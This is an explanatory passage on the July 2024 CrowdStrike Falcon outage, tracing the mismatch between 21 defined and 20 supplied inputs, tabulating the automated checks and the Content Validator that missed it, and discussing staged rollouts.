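The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how several automated checks can approve the same defect. On 19 July, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which monitors customers' computers for attacks, crashed Windows machines and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

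CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to February, when the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse communication between programs. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that supplied them provided only 20. This did no harm as long as nothing tried to read the 21st.

The company then sent out updates that specified which patterns the software should look for. The early updates accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, the company sent out two new sets of patterns, one of which required a particular value there. The list had only 20 items, so when the software looked for a 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the machine.

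Several checks could have prevented this:

| Check | Why it missed the defect |
|---|---|
| Compiling the software | Nothing compared the number of items defined with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | All of them accepted any value in the 21st place |
| Stress test of the new feature | It used one set of test patterns, which did not expose the mismatch |
| Earlier live updates | They accepted any value in the 21st place |
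| The Content Validator, a program that examines each update | It assumed that the software would supply 21 items |
| The software on the customer's machine | It did not check the length of the list before reading |

The Validator was the last automated check before the release. It compared the update with the feature's definition, and the two matched. CrowdStrike then released the new patterns without running them in the software that had to read them. It had run a test set this way when it created the feature, and it has since introduced a procedure for testing every new set.

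According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update based on earlier checks. It relied on an old test and a successful validation instead of running a new test. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested its pricing code once with the second discount blank, then let a format checker approve every new pair of discounts.

None of the programs shirked, because a program runs the same checks whether or not another program follows it. The main cause was a design fault, which included a gap common to both checks. The tests never used the 21st item, and the Validator's design assumed that the item existed. Running the same checks more often would have found nothing. The people who designed the process may have relied on the Validator and decided that a further test was unnecessary, but CrowdStrike's analysis can't establish this because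 it lists what was missing without explaining why anyone left it out.

CrowdStrike also sent the update out without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines receives a change first and the rest follow only if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had held 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since added such stages. A staged rollout reduces the loss from defects that nobody caught before release, but it also gives the earlier checkers one more check to rely on.
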